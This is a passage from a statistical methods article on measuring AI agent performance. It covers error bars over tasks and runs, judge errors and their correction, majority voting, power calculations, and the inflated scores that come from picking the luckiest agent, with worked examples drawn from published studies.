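That standard error of 2.7 points applies if the team wants to predict the agent's success on other requests of the same kind. If the team only cares about these 100 requests, the differences between them don't add error, because a repeat evaluation would use the same requests. The variance is then $\sigma^2/(NM)$, or 1,250/1,000, and the standard error is 1.1 points.

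A team that treated the 1,000 attempts as independent would get a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large for a claim about the 100 requests and too small for one about the wider population of requests. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) similarly computes standard errors across all continuations of its replayed scenarios, although ten continuations come from each scenario. Its error bars are therefore probably too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

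Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent whose success probabilities on 20 tasks were drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each task, the agent scored 48.25%. As an estimate for the population of tasks, this score had a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of 2.9. The understatement grows with more attempts per task. At 100 attempts per task, the standard error calculated this way falls to about 1.1 points, but the correct one stays near 7 because the sample still has only 20 tasks.

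Real data show a similar gap. The DeepSWE-preview coding agent averaged 31.4% over ten runs on the same 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. These figures imply a $\sigma^2$ of about 500 and a $\tau^2$ of about 1,650. The average has a standard error of about 0.3 points as an estimate of performance on those 500 tasks, and about 1.8 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks.

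*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The right target, like the choice of what to repeat, depends on what the team plans to claim.

The wider error bar is still calculated as if the tasks were a random sample. Developers often choose tasks deliberately, to cover certain skills or a range of difficulty, and in that case it isn't clear what population the tasks represent. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts at the same tasks can't correct an unrepresentative mix.

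Two tests with the same average score can differ greatly in how much of their variance comes from repeated attempts at the same question and how much from differences between questions. *New Report* (NIST, 2026), which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues at the US standards agency, compares two reasoning tests on which language models averaged about 83%. One asked questions about small tables and the other asked whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. Adding questions would therefore reduce measurement error most on the table test, while repeating attempts would help more on the logic test.

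### An intraclass correlation between tasks

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers publish an intraclass correlation with every agent's score. This is the earlier ratio, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, with tasks in place of participants. A high value means that the agent reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others. A low value means that success on any one task depends largely on chance, or that the tasks are about equally hard for the agent.

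The researchers tested agents on the 165 questions in GAIA and 50 questions drawn at random from FRAMES. GAIA's questions have three levels of difficulty and may require web searches, files or calculations. FRAMES requires agents to combine facts from several documents. Most agents tried each question 64 times. A language model compared their answers with the correct ones, and the researchers counted a run that timed out as wrong.

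| Test | Agent | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-4o with search | 22.7% | 0.561 |
| GAIA, level 1 | GPT-5 with search | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-4o with search | 6.6% | 0.304 |
| GAIA, level 3 | GPT-5 with search | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.735 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.496 |

By Mustahsan and colleagues' own figures, GPT-5 was less consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions. The average variance of a single attempt within a question, $\sigma^2$, was about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o. On those 26 questions, GPT-5's score would therefore vary by about 6 points from run to run and GPT-4o's by about 4. GPT-4o was consistent because it nearly always failed. Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was both more capable and more consistent, because its intraclass correlation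 was twice as high. But GPT-4o's intraclass correlation was low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for an agent that could solve almost none of them.

Accuracy on the 50 FRAMES questions rose by 14 points. The gain on those questions is real, because with 64 attempts per question, luck adds only about half a point of error to each agent's accuracy. The researchers also argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation rises too, which would wrongly rule out this gain, since the correlation fell from 0.735 to 0.496. Their other suggestion, to publish the variance within questions, is more useful, because that variance directly determines how much a score on fixed tasks will change between runs.

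Mustahsan and colleagues' estimated correlations fell as they added attempts. For GPT-4o on level 1, the estimate was 0.648 with two attempts per question, 0.574 with 16 and 0.561 with 64. They inferred that agents need 8 to 16 attempts per question on easier tasks, and at least 32 on hard ones, for the estimate to stabilize. Most of the decline probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed success rates as $\tau^2$ without subtracting the part due to chance, $\sigma^2/N$. That omission alone would produce estimates of about 0.64 at two attempts and 0.57 at 16. With the subtraction, an estimate from a few attempts would be imprecise but not systematically too high.

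The paper also makes the mistake of treating attempts as independent, at least in its formulas. One formula divides by the total number of attempts, which would give GPT-5 a standard error of 0.7 points on FRAMES. The reported confidence interval, 68.9% to 85.8%, instead corresponds to a standard error of 4.3 points, which is about right for a wider population of questions.

### Setters, tasks and judges together

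Each verdict in a live evaluation is grouped by setter, task and judge, and each can raise or lower it. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates a variance component for each grouping and uses these to predict the error of other evaluation designs.

Suppose the team uses different people as setters and judges. Each of its fifty setters types the same 100 requests, which gives 5,000 attempts, and five judges rate 1,000 recordings each, in a balanced mix. The 1,875 squared points of variance in a single verdict might divide up like this:

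| Source | Variance component | Number in the run | Contribution to the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 625 | 100 | 6.3 |
| Judges | 20 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Setters | 94 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Combinations of setter and task | 100 | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| Everything else | 1,036 | 5,000 | 0.2 |

Dividing each variance component by the number of times the run samples it gives its contribution to the total variance. The contributions add up to 12.4, and the square root of that gives a standard error of 3.5 points. Judges have by far the smallest component but make the second-largest contribution, because there are only five of them. Adding five more judges would lower the standard error to 3.2 points, whereas making ten attempts at every combination of setter and task, for a total of 50,000 attempts, would leave it at 3.5.

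The usual way to estimate the components is a mixed model, which fits all the verdicts at once. For a success probability $p$ with setter $s$, task $t$ and judge $j$, it takes the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + u_s + v_t + w_j + z_{st}.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. On the right, $\beta$ sets the overall level, and the other terms are the deviations due to this setter, this task, this judge and this pairing of setter and task. The model assumes that each kind of deviation follows a normal distribution around zero and estimates its variance. It can be fitted with unequal numbers and missing combinations, which any live evaluation will have.

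The resulting variances are on the log-odds scale, where the leftover variance of a single verdict is fixed at $\pi^2/3$, about 3.3. The participants in the example have a $\rho$ of 0.05 on the percentage scale, which would be roughly 0.08 on the log-odds scale. Using 0.08 in the design effect would overstate the error, so the team should first convert the results back to percentages, for instance by simulating new runs from the fitted model.

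Some of the error cancels when a team compares agents. If the same five judges rate every agent equally often, a strict judge lowers all the scores by similar amounts. The remaining error comes from interactions between judges and agents, as when a judge who is strict about clumsy movement marks down one agent more than another.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied an interaction of this kind between language models and scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. For a test with $n_T$ tasks and $n_S$ scaffolds, they compute the reliability of a ranking of models as

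$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{MS}^2/n_S + \sigma_e^2/(n_T n_S)}.$$

$\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models. $\sigma_{MT}^2$ arises because some models do better on particular tasks, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ arises because some do better with particular scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ is the remaining variation. As the number of tasks grows, the second and fourth terms in the denominator approach zero, but $\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S$ does not change.

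The researchers applied this method to about 30,000 attempts by agents on 22 benchmarks. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models were much less reliable, at 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many more tasks would have raised their reliability by less than 0.1. Adding tasks would similarly do little for a live evaluation with very few setters if some agents do better with certain setters than with others.

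These methods can't separate the interaction of all the factors from error when each combination of factors has only one score. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automatic essay scoring, had this problem despite its 14,400 scores, because it had only one for each combination of writer, task and the two parts of the scoring program. A team running a live evaluation has the same problem if each setter gives each request only once. Estimates from small samples can also come out negative, which is impossible for a variance, and the study set these to zero, as is usual. A reported zero may therefore only mean that the true component was too small to detect.

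*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, splits the variation in scores into parts due to the scenarios, the repeated conversations and the language model that judges them. The judge's randomness contributed very little. But this randomness is only how much one judge's scores vary when it scores the same conversation again, so it doesn't show whether the judge is always too lenient. To measure how much judges differ from each other, a team needs several of them, and even five give only a rough estimate. If the team knew each of the five judges' leniency exactly, an observed standard deviation of 4.5 points would still be compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.7 to 13 points.

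## Measuring errors in the judgement of success

Judges' mistakes add noise to the measured success rate. They also shift it, because the number of successes marked as failures rarely equals the number of failures marked as successes.

### How wrong verdicts move a score

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge marks as successes. Specificity is the share of true failures that the judge marks as failures. An attempt can count as a success because the agent succeeded and the judge noticed, or because the agent failed and the judge missed it. Adding the two gives

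$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true rate}).$$

Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. An agent that never fails then scores 90%, because the judge wrongly fails it one time in ten, and an agent that never succeeds scores 10%. Agents with true success rates of 80% and 70% score 74% and 66%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 8 points. The judge's errors multiply any difference between agents by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's index and which is 0.8 in this example.

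If a judge is as likely to pass a failed attempt as to fail a successful one, the mistakes cancel when the agent's true success rate is 50%. Agents below that rate score too high, and agents above it score too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, whose mistakes cancel at 75%. The paper is about language models as judges, but the algebra is the same for people.

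### What 90% accuracy means in the Playhouse

DeepMind's team measured how accurately people rated recordings of its replayed scenarios. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the raters' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was close to 90%, and concludes that rating errors cause little variance.

This is mostly right about variance. Each agent received 1,600 ratings. If its true success rate is 80% and the ratings are independent, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point with perfect raters and 1.1 with raters who have 90% sensitivity and specificity. But the imperfect raters would also lower the measured success rate by 6 points on average, and collecting more ratings would not reduce that error.

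Because rating errors shrink the differences between agents, the team would need almost 1.9 times as many ratings to tell apart two agents near 80% as it would with perfect raters. The variance is also small only if raters are about equally strict. If their sensitivities have a standard deviation of 5 points and ten people share the work, differences between raters add an error of about 1.3 points, more than the 1.1 points from all other sources.

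The balanced accuracy also leaves the size of the bias open, as three kinds of rater with the same 90% average show:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Score at a true rate of 80% | Score at a true rate of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 82% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 66% |
| 82% | 98% | 66% | 58% |

The gap between the agents is 8 points in every row, but the scores differ by up to 16 points between rows, so readers need both figures. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures and found many overly strict verdicts, but it can't tell from failures alone how many bad attempts the raters wrongly passed.

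### Reference episodes

The team checked its raters by randomly mixing reference episodes, which are recordings with known outcomes, into their ordinary work. The share of known successes that raters mark as successes estimates their sensitivity, and the share of known failures that they mark as failures estimates their specificity. With 100 known successes and a sensitivity of 90%, the sensitivity estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

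Measuring raters' errors requires knowing the true outcome of each episode. In a simulation, the program's internal state can sometimes show what it was. Otherwise, several people have to watch the recording carefully, replay the difficult parts and agree on an answer. Keeping only the recordings on which everyone agrees at once makes raters look more accurate than they are, because it removes the cases they find hard. It is safer to draw episodes at random from ordinary evaluations and determine the outcome of every one.

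Live setters are harder to check, since each judges an episode that has only just happened. They could rate reference recordings between sessions, though judging someone else's request isn't quite the same as judging their own. A team could also occasionally have a colleague secretly play the solver and deliberately fail some requests.

### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

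$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

If the observed success rate is 74% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected rate is (0.74 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or 80%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

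The corrected rate is less precise than the raw one, because the judge's accuracy is itself an estimate. For $n$ attempts, $m_1$ known successes and $m_0$ known failures, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $p$ is the observed rate, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. With 1,600 attempts and 100 reference episodes of each kind, the standard error is 3.4 points. The correction has removed a 6-point bias and tripled the standard error.

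Most of that uncertainty comes from the known successes, because when an agent succeeds 80% of the time, judges have far more successes than failures to misjudge. Using 160 known successes and 40 known failures would lower the standard error to 3.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot with about ten episodes of each kind to find a good split.

Reference episodes are only worth collecting if a team reuses them. If the team instead carefully checked 200 random episodes from the agent itself, the success rate in those episodes alone would have a standard error of 2.8 points, lower than the correction's 3.0. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a better way to use such checks, which is to measure the average error of the ordinary verdicts in the checked episodes and subtract it from the score from all episodes.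 This would lower the standard error to 2.5 points in this example. But the team would have to check 200 new episodes for every agent, whereas one reference set could serve all of the more than 500 agents that DeepMind tested, provided that judges are equally accurate on all of them.

### When the correction fails

Judges may well not be equally accurate for agents and people. Suppose an agent and a group of people both succeed 80% of the time, and judges have a specificity of 90% for both. Judges recognize 98% of the people's successes but only 90% of the agent's, because the agent often succeeds in an unusual way. The people score 80.4% and the agent 74%. If the team corrects both scores using the judges' accuracy on agents, the agent gets its true 80%, but the people get 88%. The correction widens the false gap from about 6 points to 8.

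Hiding whether a human or an agent is acting removes prejudice, but the judge can still find the agent's successes harder to recognize. Detecting this requires reference episodes from both humans and agents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares peer reviews by AI systems and by scientists, shows how a study can miss such a difference. It used a language model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model had a measured sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, but the test set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. Applying these figures to such pairs therefore rested on an assumption that the researchers called plausible but untested.

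*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which the correction made the error much larger. A language model marked the answers of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam-style biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge's Youden's index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Subtracting the judge's average error separately for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points. On mathematics questions, the two models were nearly tied and the judge seemed about equally accurate on both, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

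Accuracy figures don't transfer between kinds of judge either, so the 90% figure for people rating recordings can't simply be applied to live setters. In the Playhouse, the agent's score of 89% with live setters was 93% of the human rate, which means people playing the solver scored about 96%. Judges with 90% sensitivity and specificity can't produce a score above 90%. Unless chance played a large part, the live setters accepted at least 96% of true successes.

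The correction also becomes useless when judges are too inaccurate. At 60% sensitivity and specificity, Youden's index is 0.2, so each percentage point of error in the observed rate becomes five in the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that found only about a fifth of the known fault patterns in conversations with transaction-handling agents. If such a judge reports no faults, the true fault rate could be almost anything, and only independent human checks can narrow the range.

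Given these risks, a team should publish the raw score alongside any corrected one. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that reports too many violations. It presents the uncorrected rate as the main result and the corrected rate as a check on it. Fiedler recommends also publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity and, for comparisons, the difference in Youden's index between the systems.

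### Asking several judges

Another approach is to prevent wrong verdicts by taking a majority vote. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least three of them are right with probability

$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9^4)(0.1) + 10(0.9^3)(0.1^2) = 0.991.$$

An agent with a true rate of 80% would then score 79.5%, so nearly all of the bias disappears. The team needs the vote to get this result, because averaging the five judges' verdicts would reduce the noise but leave the score at 74%.

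Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose that a tenth of the episodes are ambiguous and each judge gets 70% of those wrong, but only 3.3% of the rest. Each judge is still right 90% of the time. A majority of five is right 91.6% of the time, but a majority of a hundred would be right only 90% of the time, because a large panel nearly always gets the ambiguous episodes wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a majority vote among language models. Nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. If the models had made errors at the same rates but independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8%). Even when all nine models agreed,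 they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi},$$

where $\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The denominator has the same form as the design effect for verdicts from one participant. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is 2.2, and it could never exceed 2.6 however many similar models joined the panel. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8, so people's errors overlapped less. But the human majority also defined the correct answers, which favours the humans.

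### Strict judging in video games

DeepMind's SIMA project trains agents to follow typed instructions in video games. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), typically five judges rated each video, and all of them had played the game for at least 16 hours. *SIMA 2* kept this number of judges because raters don't always agree on whether a task succeeded.

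The 2024 judges also had to fail any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. A judge who fails such an attempt is applying the study's definition of success correctly, so the result isn't a measurement error. The rule makes sense for an agent that should do only what it is told, and it stops agents from succeeding by trying everything they can. But it makes the success rate lower than most people would expect from the word "success", and experienced human players also failed some attempts because of it. The judges didn't know whether they were watching a person or an agent. The team doubted that a 100% success rate was attainable, because judges disagreed about the more ambiguous tasks.

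*SIMA 2* also uses stricter automatic scoring. On some tasks, the text that signals success must now stay on screen for several seconds, and on others the agent may take only a few more actions once it has finished. Partly because of such changes, the older SIMA agent scores lower than it did in 2024. Readers comparing the two papers could mistake the effect of the new rules for a decline in the agent's performance.

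### When experts disagree

More complicated work is harder to judge. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether access to a package of medical research instructions and tools improved AI-written research plans. The task was to use public genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Two experts, who didn't know which system had written each plan, rated 21 plans for overall quality from 1 to 7. The 12 plans written with the package averaged 0.39 points higher than the other 9 (5.50 against 5.11), but the two experts' ratings of the same plan differed by 0.67 points on average.

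This comparison makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. Much of the disagreement averages out over 21 plans, so the disagreement alone would add an error of only about 0.2 points to the difference between the groups. Differences between plans within each group add more error, and the 95% interval for the benefit ran from −0.04 to 0.90.

More worryingly, the intraclass correlation between the experts was −0.15, so one expert's rating was almost no help in predicting the other's. Either the experts had different ideas of quality or the plans were all about equally good, and 21 plans are too few to tell which.

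Non-experts also rated the plans. For one model, Kimi K2.6, they rated the plans written with the package 1.68 points higher, while experts saw no difference. Averaging the two groups' ratings would have hidden this disagreement. The researchers suggest that non-experts rewarded clarity and usability, whereas experts looked for statistical and methodological problems.

### What rubrics, training and adjudication can fix

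The right remedy for judges' errors depends on their cause. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by ambiguous items, by lasting differences between annotators, and by temporary lapses, for example from tiredness.

A better rubric can reduce ambiguity by settling in advance whether, for example, a potted plant lying on its side can be part of a row, or whether off-white counts as white. For research plans, Yao and colleagues propose separate scores for factual correctness, methods, biological plausibility and coherence, so that an expert who cares most about statistics and one who cares most about biology don't have to express their different opinions in a single score. But a rubric can make judges agree on the wrong thing. If it accepts any object that fits the setter's words, every judge will pass a solver who lifts the keyboard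 when the setter meant the aeroplane. Only setters know what they meant, so before the agent begins they could write down what would satisfy them.

Training and worked examples mainly reduce lasting differences between judges, such as one being stricter about clumsy movement. The team should keep some reference episodes out of the training, or judges will memorize the answers.

Adjudication catches lapses by having two people judge each attempt and a third, the adjudicator, decide when they disagree. If all three are independently right 90% of the time, the final verdict is right 97.2% of the time. A majority vote of three is equally accurate, but adjudication takes an average of 2.2 judgements per attempt instead of three. If the adjudicator sees only disagreements, they will miss any attempt that the first two people both misjudge, so the adjudicator should also judge a random sample of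 the attempts on which those two agreed.

To find out whether any of this has worked, teams often measure how far judges agree. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who pass 90% of attempts at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic of this kind. The papers weren't a random sample, so the share in the wider literature could differ. Cohen's kappa requires the same two judges throughout. For success-or-failure verdicts, Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa when the judges rotate but their number per item stays the same, and Krippendorff's alpha when that number varies. Caban also proposes that alpha be at least 0.67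 for exploratory work and at least 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system.

Judges who seem quite good can fall short of these thresholds. Two independent judges with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of 0.53 for an agent with a true success rate of 80%, and alpha would be almost the same. If the agent improved to 95%, kappa would fall to 0.25 even if the judges were just as accurate, because with so few failures, chance alone would produce most of their agreement. Judges who share a mistaken idea of success can reach a kappa of 1, so a team needs reference episodes even when its judges agree.

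## Deciding whether the score is precise enough to use

A team that wants to know whether an agent works at all can accept quite a noisy score. Choosing between two similar versions of an agent takes much more precision. The precision needed depends on the run-to-run standard deviation and the size of the difference the team cares about.

### Why noise matters in development

Developers usually improve an agent by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise its score. Most changes help by a point or two, if they help at all. If the score's random error is much larger than that, the team will keep some useless changes and discard some good ones by chance. On this argument, any metric that guides development must have low measurement error. DeepMind's *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* makes a version of this argument, calling live evaluation "too costly and high variance to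 fuel research progress", but it doesn't report how high the variance was.

Suppose a live evaluation has a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which the team has estimated from repeated runs. The difference between two agents' scores contains the error of both runs, so its standard deviation is 2√2, or 2.8 points. If one agent is truly 3 points better and each agent gets one run, the probability that the worse agent scores higher is

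$$\Phi\left(\frac{-3}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.14,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The same calculation for other differences gives:

| True difference | Wrong order, one run each | Wrong order, three runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% | 27% |
| 2 points | 24% | 11% |
| 3 points | 14% | 3% |
| 5 points | 4% | 0.1% |

An error as large as the typical improvement therefore leads to the wrong choice about a quarter of the time, which is bad but much better than a coin flip. Choices are nearly random when the improvement is a small fraction of the error. With an improvement of half a point, the worse agent would score higher 43% of the time.

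Real comparisons can be nearly that bad. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared coding agents, each paired with a language model, on the accuracy of their predictions. When two agents used the same model, the weaker one scored higher in 28 to 44% of possible draws of three runs each.

### The smallest detectable difference

Sometimes a team wants evidence that one agent is better, and not just a best guess. It then usually tests whether the difference is statistically significant. At the 5% level, two equally good agents will appear to differ in 5% of comparisons. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. With $R$ runs of each agent and a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma$, the smallest true difference that the test detects with this power is

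$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}},$$

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a $\sigma$ of 2 points, this smallest detectable difference is about 8 points for one run each and 4.6 points for three.

Solving for $R$ gives the number of runs of each agent that a team needs to detect a difference $\Delta$:

$$R = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Detecting a 3-point difference between two agents takes 7 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 63. At DeepMind's 183 hours per run, 7 runs of each agent would take one person more than a year of full-time work.

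These figures assume that the team already knows $\sigma$. With three runs of each agent, having to estimate $\sigma$ from the same six scores raises the smallest detectable difference from 4.6 to about 6.1 points. If the team runs each agent only once, it can't estimate $\sigma$ from the two scores and has to use earlier repeats or the variation between participants.

Comparing coding agents can take fewer runs, because their scores vary less. At the median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 10-point improvement takes one. In robotics, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 matched pairs of attempts are enough to distinguish two control programs 20 points apart. It also repeats another robotics team's warning that many papers may be "measuring statistical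 noise" because they include too few attempts.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. In the example, a single run of each agent has only a 19% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, because the measured difference must exceed 5.5 points to be significant. Differences above that threshold average about 7 points, more than twice the true value. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined human ratings in 41 papers from a 2019 language-processing conference, where the most common design had three people rate each of 100 items. Under typical assumptions, that design lacked adequate power unless the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

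### Picking the luckiest agent

If a team tests 20 equally good agents once each, the highest scorer will look about 3.7 points better than it is, on average. This is the expected maximum of 20 standard normal variables, 1.87, multiplied by the standard deviation of 2 points. For 100 agents the figure is 5 points, and for 500 it is about 6.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points for each copy, but a company that published only the better score would have ranked several places higher without improving its model. Some companies could do this, and the researchers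 counted 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. How much companies gained is less clear, partly because the paper gives inconsistent figures for its own simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

When the agents' true success rates differ, the top scorer is still the best choice, but its score is too high. Suppose the true rates and the measurement error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer among 20 agents will then score about 5.3 points above the group's average, and only half of that lead will reflect a higher true success rate. The simplest remedy is to run the top scorer again and report only the new score.

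### When a program does the choosing

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied programs that automatically improve an agent by proposing changes to its instructions, stored notes or tools, testing each change, and keeping those that score higher. They ran seven of these programs with six language models, for a total of 1,030 independent runs.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the programs' own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points during a run. When the researchers retested every version eight times per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2 points, so the original increases came mostly from lucky scores.

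A second experiment used 100 "skills", which are written instructions for the agent, to measure how often one attempt would identify the better of two. It did so 49.7% of the time, plus or minus 1.9 points, about as often as a coin flip would. Language models that read the full record of each attempt were no more accurate.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is recognizing good changes, not proposing them. Their evidence that the proposals were good is weaker than it looks. The best skill succeeded in 57.5% of its 160 attempts, compared with an average of 49.2% across all skills. But with 160 attempts each, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would probably also score 6 to 10 points above average. In a comparison that allowed for luck, choosing the best skill for each task gained only about 3 points more than chance would produce. Helpful skills probably exist, but bolder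 proposals might improve results as much as better tests would.

The margins between published methods are also small. Across 171 results in nine papers, new methods beat their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only 6 were averaged over more than one run. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3.4-point difference would take about 5 runs of each method on the least noisy of their four benchmarks and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

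### Noise slows progress before it stops it

A team can make progress even if some of its decisions are wrong. Suppose the true effects of its changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The team compares each change with the current version, using one new run of each, and keeps the change if it scores higher. It would gain an average of 0.40 points per change tried if scores were perfect, and 0.13 if the run-to-run standard deviation were 2 points. Noise at that level reduces progress by two thirds, so the precondition is a matter of degree.

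But the team would greatly overestimate its progress. After it had tried ten changes, the agent would be about 1.3 points better on average, while the measured improvements from the changes it kept would add up to about 12 points. The programs in Zeng and colleagues' study showed a more extreme version of this pattern.

### Reliability and cheap substitutes

If a measured score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an unrelated random error $E$, its reliability (the share of the variance that comes from real differences between agents) is

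$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

If a team runs the same evaluation twice on the same agents, the correlation between the two sets of scores estimates this ratio, because the two runs have only the true scores in common.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested 465 language models on 30 benchmarks and measured a related ratio, the spread of scores between models relative to the noise within a single training run. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, a ranking of small models was more likely to hold for large ones.

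Noise in the live score also makes every cheap substitute look worse. Let $Y$ be an agent's score on a substitute, such as a set of scripted tasks. If the live error is unrelated to $Y$, it adds nothing to the covariance, so $\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \text{Cov}(T,Y)$. But it does raise the standard deviation of the live score from $\sigma_T$ to $\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$. Therefore

$$\text{Corr}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_Y\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}} = \text{Corr}(T,Y)\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

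If the error and the true success rates both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the reliability is 0.5, and even a perfect substitute would correlate with the live score at only 0.71. DeepMind's correlation of 0.64 for scripted tasks may therefore understate how well those tasks track true success rates. If the live scores had a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation would be about 0.72, although the formula is only approximate for rank correlations. Anyone outside DeepMind would need a repeated live evaluation to make the correction properly.

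### A live evaluation that researchers repeated

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) repeated a live evaluation in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*. They tested ten chatbots: five designs, each with and without a persona (a few sentences describing the character the bot should play). Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk chose a topic, typed at least ten messages to a bot, and then rated the conversation from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, such as whether it was fun and whether the bot repeated itself. To correct for harsh and generous raters, the researchers rescaled each worker's ratings by that worker's own average and standard deviation.

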